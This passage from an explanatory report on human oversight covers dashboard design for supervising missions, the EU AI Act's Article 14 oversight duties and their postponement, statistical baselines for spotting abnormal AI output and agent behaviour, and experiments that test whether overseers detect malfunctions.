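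Each row of the board shows one mission's schedule, risk and importance, followed by icons for its main indicators and the actions available to the supervisor. The indicators combine data from the vehicles and their sensors to show how well the mission is going. A coloured extension beside an icon shows the software's forecast for that indicator. The supervisor can open further screens to diagnose a problem and intervene.

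Combining readings saves space but can hide a failing vehicle. Suppose three drones relaying radio messages each have a signal score of 80 out of 100. If one drone's score falls to 35, the average is still 65, which is above an alarm limit of 60. Showing the lowest score would reveal the problem at once, but it would also raise unnecessary alarms if two drones were enough for the mission. The designer therefore has to know how the drones depend on one another before choosing a formula. Smallman and Cook do not propose a formula. The NRC's technical report describes a related problem in nuclear plants, where a display might average readings from several coarse instruments and show the result with decimals, making it look more precise than it is.

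The board shows the weather beside the icons and also uses it to calculate an indicator, so a supervisor who sees the score fall during a storm will probably blame the storm. But a failing radio could also be contributing. Showing an expected value would help. If storms of this strength normally reduce the score by 15 points and it has fallen by 35, the other 20 points need another explanation.

The board was still a concept in 2013. Of its two main features, shading that showed time to limit helped students in the robot vacuum cleaner experiment, but forecasts had no clear benefit in an experiment where operators monitored missions with several robots. Neither experiment required people to do the board's intended job, which is to supervise several long missions and decide which one to interrupt.

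### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine, as well as AI safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. An AI system that advises plant operators could therefore fall under Article 14.

The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This includes suitable "human-machine interface tools". As appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

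- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop the system safely

The wording about anomalies comes from the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system).

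These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies standards and guidelines to work from before the duties begin. For example, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, covers Article 14 in its *Human Oversight Guideline*.

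Article 14 does not require a trend graph, a normal range, a forecast or an anomaly mark. It also sets no limit on how long an overseer may take to notice a malfunction or how many malfunctions may go unnoticed. This flexibility is understandable in a law that covers both medical devices and software for sorting job applications, but it leaves designers with the hard task of working out what performance to expect, without which "unexpected performance" has no meaning.

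The provider and the deployer could calculate different baselines. A provider can use its test data before selling the system, but a hospital's patients may differ from the people in those data. The hospital can use data from its own patients, but only after running the system for some time, and any malfunction during that period would be counted as normal.

The duty concerning over-reliance is also hard to support with a display, because an overseer can know about the danger and still accept a wrong answer. Showing the system's recent errors would give the overseer a specific reason to be careful, at least where the correct answers become known soon enough.

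### Comparing an AI system with its baseline

The methods for tanks and engines also work for the output of an AI system. Suppose a system reads 100 job applications a day and normally shortlists 20% of them. If each application is independent, the daily share has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so a band of three standard deviations runs from 8% to 32%. One week the system shortlists 26%. Nothing looks wrong on a graph of daily values, because 26% is well inside the band. But over five days and 500 applications, the standard deviation is only 1.8 points, and 26% is more than three standard deviations above normal. As with the fouling tank, whether the overseer sees the change depends on the time window.

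The change may still be harmless. Suppose the job calls for a licence, and the system normally shortlists 50% of applicants who have one and 10% of those who do not. The expected share then depends on the applicants:

expected share = 50% × share with a licence + 10% × share without

The expected share is 20% when 25% of applicants have a licence and 26% when 40% do. If the actual share also rises to 26%, the residual is zero, and the system is treating applicants as it always has. An overseer with only a fixed normal range would have investigated the rise as a fault.

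But the residual could still be zero if the system has rejected good candidates since its first day. To check, the employer could have a person review some of the rejected applications without seeing the system's decision.

Overseers of AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, have more to follow, such as the number of steps in a task or the share of steps that fail. Each kind of task also needs its own baseline, as each operating mode of a plant does. If an agent takes about 10 steps to answer a question and 200 to repair a program, and does each equally often, a band of three standard deviations around the mean for all its tasks would reach 390 steps. The agent could then take 300 steps to answer a simple question and still be within the band.

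### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, considers how regulators might check that a system meets Article 14. The methods range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how well people oversee the system.

Someone using a checklist could confirm that a display has a baseline and a stop button, but not that anyone would notice a malfunction. The setup in the heart-sound experiment might well have passed such a checklist, because the physicians could replay every recording, yet most of them did not notice that the AI was getting worse.

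Experimenters can introduce known malfunctions and record how many overseers detect them, how long detection takes, and how often overseers report a malfunction that is not there. Precise estimates require many overseers. If 18 of 20 detect a malfunction, the observed detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

The test also has to resemble the job. The criteria for experiments in the NRC's technical report include whether the system, the people and the events represent those in a real plant, and tests of AI oversight need to be judged the same way. An overseer who meets a malfunction every few minutes during a test will expect the next one, while at work there may be none for weeks. Even one malfunction per eight-hour shift would be unrealistically frequent for many systems, and testing 20 overseers for one such shift each would take 160 hours of their time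 to produce 20 observations.
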